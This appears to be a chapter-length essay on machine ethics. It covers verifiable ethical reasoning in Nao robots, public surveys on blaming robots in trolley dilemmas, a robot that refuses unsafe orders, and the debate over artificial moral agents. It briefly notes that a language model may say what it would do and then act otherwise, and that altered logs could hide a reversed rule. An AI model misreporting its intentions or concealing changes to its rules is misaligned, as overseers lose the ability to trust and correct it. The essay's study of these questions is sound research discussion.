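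Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, built a log of this kind into another Nao. Their "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, stores the options the robot considered, the predicted results and the reasons for its choice. They also replaced the single score with readable rules. When the robot has an order, it compares two options first by the danger to the human, then by how well they fulfil the order, and finally by the danger to itself. An inspector could spot a reversed rule more easily than a minus sign in a formula, unless whoever reversed it had also altered the log.

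Bremner and colleagues also improved on the e-puck engine's way of finding a rescue. The e-puck's controller had to generate every place the robot could go, which works on a small grid but not in a house. The new robot plans extra actions only when its ordinary options would leave the human in danger. In one test, errors in the predicted walking times made it arrive from the side. With an added rule that allowed more waiting time at the meeting point when the human was still far from danger, it stood directly in the human's path.

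### What a proof can guarantee

Because the rules are readable, a computer can also check every case the program could face. Dennis and colleagues did this for a simplified consequence engine and proved that it would choose an action that put a human in the hole only if every other action did too.

Before that, they had tested the engine in a simulated world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and two humans, each with a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. One human never fell in, but the other did with a probability of about 72%. The robot always began by moving to a far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, which put the hole between it and the second human. It followed its rule correctly at every step, but the engine simulated only one action ahead, so it could not account for this first move making a later rescue impossible.

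Bremner and colleagues checked the rules on their physical robot in a similar way. When the robot had two options, each proof took under a minute. With three, there were so many combinations that they stopped the computer after a week. They succeeded only after adding assumptions about the world. One was that if option A is safer than B, and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C. Each proof then took about three days. The proofs cover only what the robot chooses given the information it has, not whether that information is true.

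### What the robots were told in advance

The experiments show that a machine can predict a simple accident and act in time to prevent it. In each experiment, however, the researchers had already dealt with most of what makes such situations hard. The team gave the e-puck the hole's position, so it did not have to recognise the hole. A tracking system located the robots, and a laptop ran the simulation. The engine modelled H as moving in a straight line, which was nearly accurate because the team had programmed H to do so.

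The researchers also defined harm in advance, as a fall into the hole or closeness to a marked place. Dennis and colleagues acknowledged that their engine could not vary this definition with the context or work out its own priorities. They expected this approach to be too simple for homes, where a person's privacy may conflict with a reason to report something. In the tablets example, it is easy to predict that the woman will miss a dose, but much harder to predict how she will react to a third reminder or to say how bad it would be to go against her wishes.

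Winfield and colleagues quote the moral philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper on the 2014 robot. She thought that any plausible moral theory pays some attention to consequences, so the robot could attend to "one kind of moral consideration". She distinguished this from being able to choose the right action after weighing every consideration. Her distinction seems fair, and it applies equally to the Nao robots.

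### A successor that follows the whole course of action

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, name the consequence engine and Arkin's governor as the closest predecessors of their design. They object that both judge single actions or short plans, while harm can build up from many small steps that each look acceptable. Their system keeps a running total of violations, which they call mechanical guilt, and can plan several steps ahead. They also extend it to groups of machines, whose individually harmless actions may be dangerous in combination. Such a planner might have kept the robot on the grid from moving to the far corner.

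At each step, a filter corrects the action *u*₀ that the robot's controller proposes. It chooses the action *u* that minimises:

(*u* – *u*₀)² + *η*Ψ(*u*)

The first term keeps the correction small. Ψ is the weighted total of all the violations the action would cause, and *η* sets how much they matter. Suppose a robot's speed limit is 1 metre a second, its controller proposes 2, and Ψ is the amount by which the chosen speed exceeds the limit. If *η* is 1, the filter chooses 1.5, which is still over the limit. It lowers the speed to 1 only if *η* is at least 2.

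Winfield's rule put the human's safety strictly first, but this filter weighs violations against keeping to the controller's original plan, so someone has to set *η* high enough. The filter is also as easy to reverse as the Nao's score. If *η* is –1, it chooses 2.5 metres a second, faster than the controller's original plan.

The results so far are illustrative, and people still have to define each violation and its weight. Prediction is also harder outside the laboratory, as Jindal and colleagues found when they tested the AI models of 2025. Models have improved since then, and a robot that used one as its consequence engine could consider far more than holes and buttons. It would still need a rule for choosing between two people in danger, and a way to stick to its choice.

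## What people expect of robots and when a robot should refuse an order

Winfield's team left it to ethicists to decide whom a robot should save when it can't save everyone. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts University, asked ordinary people this kind of question. Scheutz also worked with Gordon Briggs on a robot that can refuse an order and explain why.

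### The parts of moral competence

Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, argued that any robot that works with, looks after or helps people needs moral competence. They based its components on what makes humans morally competent:

- **Norms and a moral vocabulary.** The robot needs a system of norms, and the words and concepts to talk about them.
- **Moral judgment.** It has to recognise when someone has broken a norm and assess how serious this is.
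- **Moral action.** It has to choose what to do in light of its norms, including when they conflict.
- **Moral communication.** It has to explain its choices to the people they affect.

In an interview with Brown University (2014), Malle gave the example of a cancer patient who begs a medical robot for more morphine when the supervising doctor can't be reached. One norm requires the robot to relieve pain, and another forbids it from giving drugs without approval. Whichever it follows, the patient or the doctor will want to know why. Most earlier designs concentrated on the choice, but Malle and Scheutz gave equal weight to the conversation about it. People usually learn through such conversations that someone else's norms differ from their own.

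Malle's group still had to find out which norms people would want a robot to have, so they ran experiments with members of the public. The Andersons had taken their norms from ethicists.

### A runaway train in a mine

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported the first comparison of people's moral judgments about humans and robots. In two online experiments, 316 people read a version of the trolley problem, a dilemma about killing one person to save several. In a coal mine, either a repairman or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" sees that a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes. The train will hit a wall and kill all four unless the repairman or robot diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill a miner working there.

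Some participants said whether diverting the train was morally permissible. Others learned what the repairman or robot had decided and said whether it was morally wrong. People also rated how much blame the decision deserved, from 0 to 100. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, give these results:

| Decision | People who called it wrong | Average blame |
|---|---|---|
| Human diverts the train | 49% | 60 |
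| Human does nothing | 15% | 12 |
| Robot diverts the train | 13% | 40 |
| Robot does nothing | 30% | 29 |

People seemed to hold the robot to a different standard than the human. Nearly four times as many people condemned the human as condemned the robot for sacrificing the one miner, and twice as many condemned the robot as condemned the human for letting the four die. But the robot still got more blame for acting than for doing nothing, so people were not simply demanding that it save the greater number.

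The evidence about what people thought permissible was weaker. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) reanalysed the answers of 127 people from the first experiment in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* and found that 73.5% would permit the robot to divert the train and 65.4% would permit the human to. A gap that small could easily be due to chance in a sample of that size.

### What happened when researchers repeated it

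Scheutz and Malle later ran a series of studies with more than 3,000 Americans. According to Komatsu and colleagues, people in these replications no longer differed in what they permitted humans and robots to do. A small difference in blame remained. People blamed humans and robots about equally for diverting the train, but blamed robots more than humans for doing nothing.

Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine being the repairman and find reasons for his decision, but that this is harder to do for a robot. If that is right, people want the same thing from both but are more willing to excuse the human.

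The group also tested whether this held outside the United States. An earlier Japanese study by Komatsu had not found the American pattern, though its methods differed. In a new experiment, 503 Japanese adults gave the robot 30.4 points of blame for doing nothing and the human 22.0. A second experiment compared 712 Japanese students with 422 Americans, using a more graphic story in which the only way to stop the train was to open a chute and drop a worker to his death along with a loaded cart.

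| | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who would permit opening the chute | 56.8% | 54.8% |
| Japanese who would permit it | 39.7% | 50.6% |
| Average blame for opening it, both countries | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Average blame for not opening it, both countries | 14.3 | 23.7 |

The Japanese students were more willing to let the robot kill one person than to let the human do so, while the Americans made no distinction. In both countries, people blamed the robot more than the human for not acting. The difference among the Americans was too small to be reliable by itself, so the agreement between the countries is encouraging but not conclusive.

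### Whether the robot's looks matter

The phrase "state-of-the-art repair robot" could suggest anything from a box on wheels to an android, so in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz illustrated the same story with a drawing of a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot, a stationary AI system or a human. In their first experiment, with 633 people, the mechanical robot got 24.0 points of blame for diverting the train and 31.4 for doing nothing. The human got 47.9 for diverting it and 27.8 for doing nothing. People blamed the humanoid robot and the AI system much as they blamed the human, more for acting than for doing nothing.

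Malle and Scheutz concluded that appearance changes moral judgment, but their evidence is mixed. The difference between the two robots could have been due to chance. A second experiment, with 941 people, did not reproduce the result because people blamed every agent more for acting. The results of a third, with 423 people, leaned only weakly in the original direction.

The wording of the story also affected the results, even when the act and the deaths were the same. In the first experiment, the difference between the human and the mechanical robot disappeared when the story described the choice as whether to "direct the train toward the single miner" instead of whether to switch it onto the side rail.

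University of Helsinki researchers reported a different effect of appearance in *Moral Uncanny Valley* (2021). According to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality*, people thought a decision less ethical when a humanoid robot made it than when a human or a traditional-looking robot did. Malle and Scheutz had found that people judged a robot more like a person when it was drawn to look human. The two groups measured different things, but a designer could not tell from these studies how a robot should look for people to judge it fairly.

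People's beliefs about a machine's abilities may matter more. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports a randomised experiment in which people judged a machine more as they would a human when they thought it was better able to plan and act, but not when they thought it was better able to feel.

### Other settings, other patterns

In the original story, the miner's death was a side effect of saving the others. Scheutz and Malle rewrote it so that hitting him was what slowed the train, and showed the new version to 199 people. This time people judged the human and the robot alike. Overall, 36% called diverting the train wrong and 16% called doing nothing wrong. But the new version also stressed that the four "would survive", and Scheutz and Malle acknowledged that this emphasis might explain the result. In a later experiment by other researchers, however, more people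 wanted a robot to use one victim to save the rest than wanted a human to do so.

Military orders change the pattern again. In *AI in the Sky*, a drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system has to choose between launching a missile that endangers a child and cancelling a strike that might prevent a terrorist attack. For each agent, more than 80% of participants said it should launch. According to the summary of the results in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, people blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the machines about equally for either. In the mine, it was the human whom people excused for holding back. *AI in the Sky* suggests that people see a pilot as part of a military structure that can justify his actions, and less readily see a machine that way.

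People do not always want robots to save the greater number. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people about rescues after an accident, in which doing nothing was not an option. People preferred a robot to save one innocent victim over two people who had caused the accident. When all the victims were equally innocent or guilty, they preferred it to save the two. They were more tolerant of human lifeguards and accepted either choice from them.

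Some studies directly contradict the 2015 findings. In an experiment by Yuyan Zhang and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, people considered diverting a trolley less permissible and more blameworthy when an AI did it. In three studies, Meier, Wylie and Laham (*Who's to Blame?*, 2025) found that blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, not on whether it was a human or a machine.

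### Mentioning the programmers

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, reused the mine scenario with 1,002 American adults. Some judged the repairman and some judged the robot. Others read that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and judged either the robot or the engineers.

| What people judged | Permissible | Should be done |
|---|---|---|
| The repairman diverting the train | 71.1% | 73.1% |
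| The robot diverting it | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The robot diverting it, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers programming it to divert | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The 5.6-point gap in the last column could be chance, so this result supports the replications in which people applied the same norms to humans and robots. It doesn't test the difference in blame, because Chen and Xie didn't measure blame. They also used the phrase about directing the train "toward the single miner", which had removed that difference in the earlier study.

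Their new result is that people became more reluctant to sacrifice the miner once the story mentioned programmers. Chen and Xie point out that a repairman has to decide under pressure, while programmers have time to think and can foresee the consequences. People may reasonably expect more of someone who plans a death, or they may just distrust the company.

### Five conditions for accepting an order

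A robot with norms will sometimes receive an order that conflicts with them. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, noted that most robots that could reject an order did so only because they didn't know how to carry it out or were unable to. People also refuse for other reasons, including moral ones. Briggs and Scheutz listed five conditions that an order has to meet before a robot accepts it:

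1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do it.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to do it.
3. Priority and timing: it is free to do it now.
4. Social role: its relationship to the speaker obliges it to do it.
5. Permissibility: doing it would not violate any norm.

The fourth condition makes obedience depend on who gives the order, which Asimov's Second Law does not. Murphy and Woods had proposed something similar, and Briggs and Scheutz turned it into rules a program could apply. A supervisor can give ordinary orders, and a smaller group of administrators can also give certain orders reserved for them. The robot has no obligation to obey anyone else.

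A single rule combines the fourth and fifth conditions. If *φ* is what the speaker wants done, the robot adopts it as a goal when:

obliged(*φ*) ∧ ¬permitted(¬*φ*)

The robot must be obliged to do *φ* and must not be permitted to leave it undone. The demonstration used only one norm, that a robot may leave *φ* undone if *φ* is unsafe. An action is unsafe if it could harm any agent, including the robot itself.

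### The robot at the edge of the table

Briggs and Scheutz tested the procedure on a Nao, the small humanoid that the Andersons and Winfield had also used. The robot was on a table, where it sat down and stood up when a person told it to. The person then told it to walk forward, towards the edge.

The robot knew how to walk, was obliged to obey this speaker, and had not yet recorded the edge or any other danger, so it accepted the goal. The walking routine first switched on the robot's sonar, which detected no surface ahead. The routine then failed and recorded the reason, and the robot replied that it couldn't walk forward because there was "no support ahead".

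When the person repeated the order, the robot now believed that the surface ahead was missing. Under another rule, moving forward a metre without support ahead may harm the robot unless an exception applies. The order therefore failed the fifth condition before the robot tried to carry it out, and this time the robot objected that walking was unsafe.

The person then promised to catch the robot. The rule about the edge allowed for exceptions, and because of the promise, walking no longer counted as unsafe. When the person gave the order a third time, the robot agreed and walked off the table.

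In this conversation, the person can find out why the robot refuses and give it a fact that changes its decision. The engineers in "Runaround" could have told Speedy this way that their lives depended on the selenium, though Speedy would also have needed a rule that made an exception when their lives were at risk.

The weakness is that the robot accepts the promise without checking whether the person is close enough to catch it or has dropped it before. The check on the speaker's role gives some protection, since the robot would refuse the order from a passing stranger, but a careless supervisor could still break the robot.

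The safety norm is also too simple for most jobs. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* observes that the demonstration swaps Asimov's Second and Third Laws, because the robot puts its own safety above an order. Any possible harm to any agent, including the robot, is enough for it to refuse, whatever the order would achieve, so a rescue robot would refuse to enter a burning building to reach a child unless somebody had written an exception. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*, Briggs and Scheutz describe the norm as guarding against "inadvertent or needless damage", which is more sensible, but a robot would have to work out when damage is needless.

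Briggs and Scheutz presented the conversation as a proof of concept. In other demonstrations, the robot refused to walk into an obstacle and refused an order from someone who did not have the right relationship to the robot. They wrote the explanation for each kind of refusal by hand. They planned to test the system on many more orders and to run tests in which people would tell a Nao robot to find and knock down towers of soda cans.

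### Refusing to hide the tablets

The procedure is more interesting when an order puts a person at risk rather than the robot. Suppose the elderly woman has refused her tablets, and her daughter tells the care robot to crush them into her mother's soup. The robot knows how to do this, is able to, and has nothing else to do. If its only supervisors are the nurses and the doctor, it can refuse because it is not obliged to obey the daughter.

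If a nurse gives the order, only the fifth condition can lead the robot to refuse. The norm from the demonstration would not, because a tablet the doctor prescribed is unlikely to hurt the patient. The robot would need a further norm against tricking patients or forcing treatment on them. The procedure determines when a norm applies to an order, but someone has to supply the norm.

*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes surveys in which people accepted a human nurse's decision to medicate a patient by force but rejected the same decision by a robot. They also found it acceptable for either a human or a robot nurse to disobey an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. These results suggest that people would support a robot that refused to drug the soup, and would object more if it obeyed than if a human nurse had drugged the soup herself.

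Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and how robots should say 'no'*, argue that the phrasing of a refusal matters. If the robot tells the nurse only that it can't do that, she may assume it is broken and crush the tablets herself. If it says the patient has refused them, she has a reason to go and talk to the patient.

### What surveys of expectations can settle

Surveys can predict how people will react to a robot, which matters to anyone planning to use one in a hospital. They can also reveal expectations that designers missed, such as the stricter standard for robots that force medication on patients. But as Chen and Xie acknowledge, such data cannot establish moral truths. A choice could be wrong even if most people approve of it.

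The results also conflict with each other. In the chute experiment, slightly more than half the participants would have permitted the robot to kill one worker to save four. Yet participants blamed it almost twice as much for doing so as for letting the four die. A company could follow what people permit and build a robot that opened the chute, but it would avoid more blame by building one that did nothing.

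In Chen and Xie's experiment, 78.7% thought the robot should divert the train, but only 65.3% thought engineers should program it to. An engineer can't satisfy both groups, because she decides what the robot will do by programming it. The survey doesn't show which answers deserve more weight, but the answers about the engineers are probably the better guide for her, since every real robot has programmers and the people who judged the robot alone may not have been thinking about them.

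Answers that change with the wording are even weaker evidence. If people distinguish between humans and robots under one phrasing but not another, it is hard to say which answer expresses their standard. It helps to ask people for their reasons, as Malle's group did after each judgment. In the first of the experiments with drawings, 35.5% of participants said that a machine was not a proper target for blame, often because it lacked moral capacities or because its programmers were responsible. Many of them had set the blame slider to zero, which lowered the robot's average but did not show that they approved of what it did.

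The mine story also requires the robot to choose, so it doesn't show whether people want robots to make such choices. Bigman and Gray examined this in nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war, reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, and found that people generally did not want machines to make them.

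## The dispute over whether robots should make moral decisions

Philosophers and engineers also disagree about whether anyone should build machines that make moral decisions. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined the reasons machine ethicists had given for building such machines and found none good enough. They called for a moratorium on selling robots said to have ethical reasoning skills until someone offers better reasons for building them.

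They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally without human input at the time, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety and security. They discuss seven reasons for building one: that such robots are inevitable, that they would prevent harm, that complex robots need moral competence, that the public would trust them, that they would refuse to help with wrongdoing, that they would reason better than people, and that building them would teach people about morality.

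Two detailed replies followed. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight researchers and commentators, including the Andersons and Winfield, discussed the reasons separately and often disagreed with one another. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan (2021) defended building artificial moral agents for some purposes but not all.

### Whether a safe robot is enough

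Matthias Scheutz wrote that the only way to minimise harm to people was to build morally competent robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features or restricting where people use them. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. They argue that builders who only want a robot not to hurt people should call it "safe", and that the word "moral" may also lead users to believe the robot cares about them.

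Formosa and Ryan call the choice between safe and moral robots "a false dichotomy". They describe three kinds of situation in which safety is not enough:

- Doing nothing allows harm. A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it won't pull anyone out either.
- One person's safety conflicts with another's, as when a robot nurse has too little medicine for everyone.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses her medicine.

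The philosopher Fabio Fossa adds the case of a very ill patient who thinks clearly and decides to stop eating. Her robot keeps feeding her without injuring her. The robot has done nothing unsafe in Fossa's sense, but many people would say it had wronged her.

These cases show that safety isn't all that matters, but they don't show that the robot has to work out the answer itself. Its maker could program it never to feed anyone who refuses and to tell a nurse instead. A hospital could give the robot nurse a policy for scarce medicine, and a robot lifeguard could pull people out of a river simply because that was its job. These are all examples of operational morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept it and give up only the idea that "safe" covers everything a good designer should consider.

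Alejandro Rosas, another philosopher among the eight, thinks this solution will stop working once robots can learn about any subject and move around freely. Nobody could then write a rule for every situation, so he thinks robots will need moral reasoning of their own. A care robot with a narrow job can still work like a cash machine, which doesn't reason about honesty because its programmers have already turned honesty into rules for paying out the right amount. The disagreement about safety therefore depends largely on how well designers can predict the situations a robot will face.

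### Keeping robots out of difficult situations

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would rather limit those situations than give robots moral competence. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but its unpredictability is harmless because the program does nothing else. According to Formosa and Ryan, Robbins later called this approach "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, works inside a box, so it never has to avoid hitting someone with a plate.

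Sparing driverless cars from moral decisions would require special zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that everywhere else people would still have to rely on human drivers, whom they expect to be more dangerous. Even inside a zone, one car might break down in front of another. The objection is strong for cars but weaker for household robots. A household robot has to work near its owner, but its maker can still limit what it does there, for example by making it unable to open the medicine cupboard so that it never has to decide who gets the medicine.

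The claim that moral robots are inevitable fails for a similar reason. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that robots will work where lives are at stake, but deny that they must therefore take on a moral role. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls, uses a caller's speech and breathing to estimate the risk of a heart attack, and the human operator decides what to do. Fossa objects that Corti only advises. He argues that when a machine takes over a whole task that involves moral judgment, such as driving, people can ban the machine, ignore the moral side of the task, or build the machine to deal with it. Fossa prefers the last option, but it is not inevitable if people can choose the other two. Winfield agreed with the critics that moral robots are not inevitable, but thought their call to halt commercial development was premature, since only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed.

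### Trust, misuse and better judgment

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whom or what the public would be trusting. Trust in the algorithm would require someone to open it to inspection, trust in the designers would require a code of conduct, and trust in the development process would require standards and certificates. They also find it inconsistent to say that robots are unpredictable and then ask people to trust them.

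Formosa and Ryan reply that trust can rest on predicting what something will do or on understanding why it does it. Adding ethics may make a machine's reasons clearer but its behaviour less predictable. For example, an ordinary bomb explodes unless it malfunctions, but one with ethical constraints might not explode if it detected a child. They conclude that trust is not an argument for or against moral machines in general. Winfield was sceptical too, and noted that nobody had tested the claim in field trials.

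One argument for letting robots make moral decisions is that a robot that recognised wrongdoing could refuse to be misused. In the film *Robot & Frank*, for example, a retired burglar persuades his robot to help him steal. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that it is often unclear what counts as misuse. If an elderly man asks for a fourth glass of wine, a robot that brings it does what he wants but may damage his health.

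The defenders give different answers. The philosopher Erica Neely thinks a care robot should probably refuse to bring its owner wine, because he accepted the robot to look after his health, though she would treat a dying patient differently. She thinks a robot that only fetches things should bring it. Formosa and Ryan think a human relative should usually bring the wine, and they don't expect a robot to do worse at such judgments. Their disagreement supports the critics, who doubt that anyone can say clearly what a good robot would do. But human carers have no agreed answer either, and someone still has to decide whether to bring the wine.

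The boldest claim is that robots could become better moral reasoners than people. In 2001, the philosopher Eric Dietrich suggested that humans should leave the planet to machines that would be morally far better than people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that calling a machine morally better requires a standard of moral truth, and philosophers dispute whether one exists and whether people could know it. They add that good judgment may require emotions, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the ability to make them.

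Formosa and Ryan compare a driver and a driverless car, each about to crash. The driver reacts by instinct, while the car may have time to consider who would be hurt. Formosa and Ryan think the car's response is better, and that we can say so without settling whether moral truths exist. But it is better only if the car considers the right things. On the loss of moral skill, Adam Poulsen recalls Socrates's worry that writing would make people forgetful. Neither side offers evidence of what happens to people who live with such robots.

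The last reason is that building moral machines would teach people about morality, as Gips had hoped. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason, which depends on emotion, evolution and even irrelevant details of a situation. Formosa and Ryan cite the principle the Andersons extracted from ethicists' judgments as something people did learn. Even if they are right, this is a reason to build robots in laboratories, which the moratorium would still allow because it would cover only sales.

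### How much depends on the word "moral"

Ben Byford, who hosts a podcast on machine ethics, thinks the argument about safety is "over semantics", because the same behaviour can count as a safety feature or an ethical one. Fossa thinks the critique succeeds only against people who regard artificial moral agents as equal to human ones. He would describe the machines as tools that act within limits people care about morally. Philosophers had already used "moral agent" in different ways for years.

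Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argued for a "mind-less morality". They held that an agent must be able to respond to its surroundings, change its state without an outside stimulus, and change the rules by which its state changes. Such an agent, they argued, can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. This avoids Gips's question of whether a well-behaved robot is really ethical.

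Whether something meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the features an observer takes into account. An owner who watches her robot learn her habits sees its rules change, while an engineer may see a single learning program that stays the same. Floridi and Sanders then call an agent morally good if all its actions respect a threshold, and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is a speed of 0.3 metres a second near children, a robot that reaches 0.4 near them even once is evil, though nobody has to blame it. The definition is easy to apply to a robot's records, but someone still has to choose the threshold. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* objects that such theories give agency a new, narrower meaning without explaining why anyone should accept it.

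Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, held that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She used a traditional account of action with five conditions:

1. The agent has mental states, including an intention to act.
2. It does something outwardly.
3. Its internal state causes what it does.
4. This has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

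Johnson thought computers could meet every condition for moral agency except having mental states and an intention to act. She believed this intention came from freedom. For example, two men may have the same beliefs and desires about a woman, but only one chooses to shoot her.

Johnson concludes that computers can never be moral agents, but her argument only gives reason to doubt that they can be. She calls human freedom somewhat mysterious and says people have no way of knowing whether an unpredictable computer is free in the same way. This objection doesn't undermine her account of responsibility. A landmine may kill a child years after a war, and although nobody meant to kill that child, the people who designed and laid the mine are still part of what happened. Similarly, Johnson says that people who release a learning program they can't predict are taking a risk, which at least narrows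 the responsibility gap.

Joanna Bryson bases her position partly on ownership. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she argues that because people own robots and determine their goals, nobody should describe robots as persons or hold them responsible for what they do. She says that doing so dehumanises real people and leads to poor decisions about resources and responsibility. In *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) later argued that nobody should manufacture a moral subject, a being to whom people have obligations. People will own whatever they manufacture, she reasoned, and nobody should own a moral subject. *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* likewise concludes that people are obliged not to build AI to which they would have obligations.

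Formosa and Ryan reply that babies can suffer and nobody may enslave them, which is a reason to treat them well, not to stop having children. The comparison is weak because companies make robots to sell, and parents don't have children for that reason. Even so, Bryson's argument about moral subjects doesn't rule out most of the machines in this dispute, because a robot can weigh a patient's wishes against her health without being able to suffer. Bryson accepts that intelligence alone doesn't make something a moral subject.

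The dispute is partly about the word "moral" and partly about the machine itself. A company could sell a robot that weighs its owner's wishes against risks to other people and acts without asking anyone, yet never call it moral. Johnson's denial that the robot is a moral agent would then no longer contradict anything the company says, and users would have one less reason to think it cares about them. But van Wynsberghe and Robbins would still ask who set the weights, whether anyone can predict the results, and why a person couldn't decide instead. Formosa and Ryan also start from nearly the same definition of an artificial moral agent as their opponents, so the two sides are mostly discussing the same thing.

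### A drunk owner and his car keys

The critics' case can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. A robot that makes moral decisions in situations its makers did not foresee will sometimes be wrong, and there is no agreed standard for checking it.
2. Its mistakes can injure people or override choices that were theirs to make.
3. Fixed rules, limited tasks and human decisions can provide most of the benefits with less risk.
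4. Therefore, companies should not sell robots that make moral decisions.

The defenders can argue:

1. Some robots worth having will meet situations in which safety alone doesn't settle what to do and no person can decide in time.
2. In these situations, following a fixed rule or doing nothing can also hurt people.
3. In at least some of them, a robot that weighs the moral considerations will do better on the whole.
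4. Therefore, companies should build some robots that weigh them.

Suppose a man has drunk most of a bottle of wine and tells his household robot to bring him the car keys. On either argument, the robot should refuse, because unlike the woman who refuses her tablets, he is putting other people at risk. The robot's maker can build in a rule against bringing keys to anyone who is drunk, so the robot doesn't need moral reasoning to refuse. It does need good perception, since a man who is slurring his words may be having a stroke.

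Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a harder case, in which a woman who has been drinking tries to escape domestic violence but her car's breathalyser stops it from starting. They use the case to show how difficult it is to program the right answer. Formosa and Ryan reply that an ordinary breathalyser can't take her danger into account. Poulsen defends moral machines but would keep moral reasoning out of a breathalyser because its main purpose is safety.

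Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose that one in every 1,000 drunk owners who ask a robot for the keys really does need to drive away from danger. A robot that always refuses makes one mistake. A robot that judges each request and is right 99% of the time makes about ten, nearly all of them by giving keys to someone who should stay at home. Let *D* be the average harm from wrongly handing over the keys and *L* the harm from wrongly withholding them. The robot that judges does less harm only if:

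9.99*D* + 0.01*L* < *L*

So *L* must be about ten times *D*. It could be, because most drunk drives end without a crash, while a violent partner may kill. But the robot can refuse the keys and call the police, which reduces *L*. And once people learn that the robot makes exceptions, some will lie to it. The defenders' premise that no person can decide in time is also weaker here than in a car about to crash, because someone at an emergency call centre can often help within minutes.

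The fixed rule doesn't help if the man finds the keys himself. A robot that only avoids causing harm would let him go. A robot that physically stopped him might injure him, and one that reported every owner who picked up his keys after a drink would report people who only wanted a coat from the car. The defenders have a better case here, because the right response depends on how drunk he is and what he is about to do. The robot could warn him or call a relative, which would do little damage if it had misjudged him. Letting it lock him in would be much riskier.

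### Robots that already respond to moral considerations

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins treated moral reasoning as something engineers add to a robot, and advised them to "simply not do it". A robot directed by a language model may have no separate ethics component to leave out. The model has learned from human writing what people think of drunk driving, so it may refuse to bring a drunk person their car keys even without a rule against it. On the ASIMOV benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people about most instructions even without a constitution, a written set of rules for its behavior.

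Rosas argued in 2019 that if machines could learn facts about the whole social world, it would be unwise to stop them from learning that harm is bad. This argument is more practical now. A household robot that understood alcohol, cars and keys but not why drunk driving matters would be more dangerous than one that understood all of them.

The proposed moratorium also suits such robots poorly, because it covers robots claimed to have ethical reasoning skills. A company could comply by removing the claim from its advertising and selling the same robot. A restriction on what robots may do would be harder to avoid. Envelopment, as Formosa and Ryan describe it, requires people to know an AI's training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. People can hardly know the inputs of a robot that responds to anything its owner says, but its maker can still limit its outputs, for example with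 ordinary software that keeps its arm away from the key cabinet.

The fact that a model responds to moral considerations doesn't settle whether it should make the decision. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (phronesis is Greek for practical wisdom) argues that behaving like a virtuous person is not enough, because virtuous people act for the right reasons and experience a situation as calling for a certain response, while machines only infer patterns. But a pedestrian who might have been run over is just as safe whether or not the robot that withheld the keys experienced anything.

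But the robot's reasons, in a more ordinary sense, affect what it will do next time. If it refused only because the request resembled others that people had refused, it might hand over the keys when the man said he just wanted to move the car off the drive. Testers can check for this by rewording the request, without first deciding whether the model is conscious. Asking the robot what it would do is less reliable. Winfield wants owners to be able to ask a robot what it would do if they fell. A language model can answer such questions fluently, but it may not then do what it said.

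Another possibility is to use the model only for advice. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) describes a moral adviser made from several language models. An adviser leaves the decision to a person, which addresses the critics' concern about autonomy. It could help the man with the car keys if he asked in the afternoon how to get home from dinner. By midnight he would be unable to weigh the advice, and a robot that could only advise him would have to bring him the keys.
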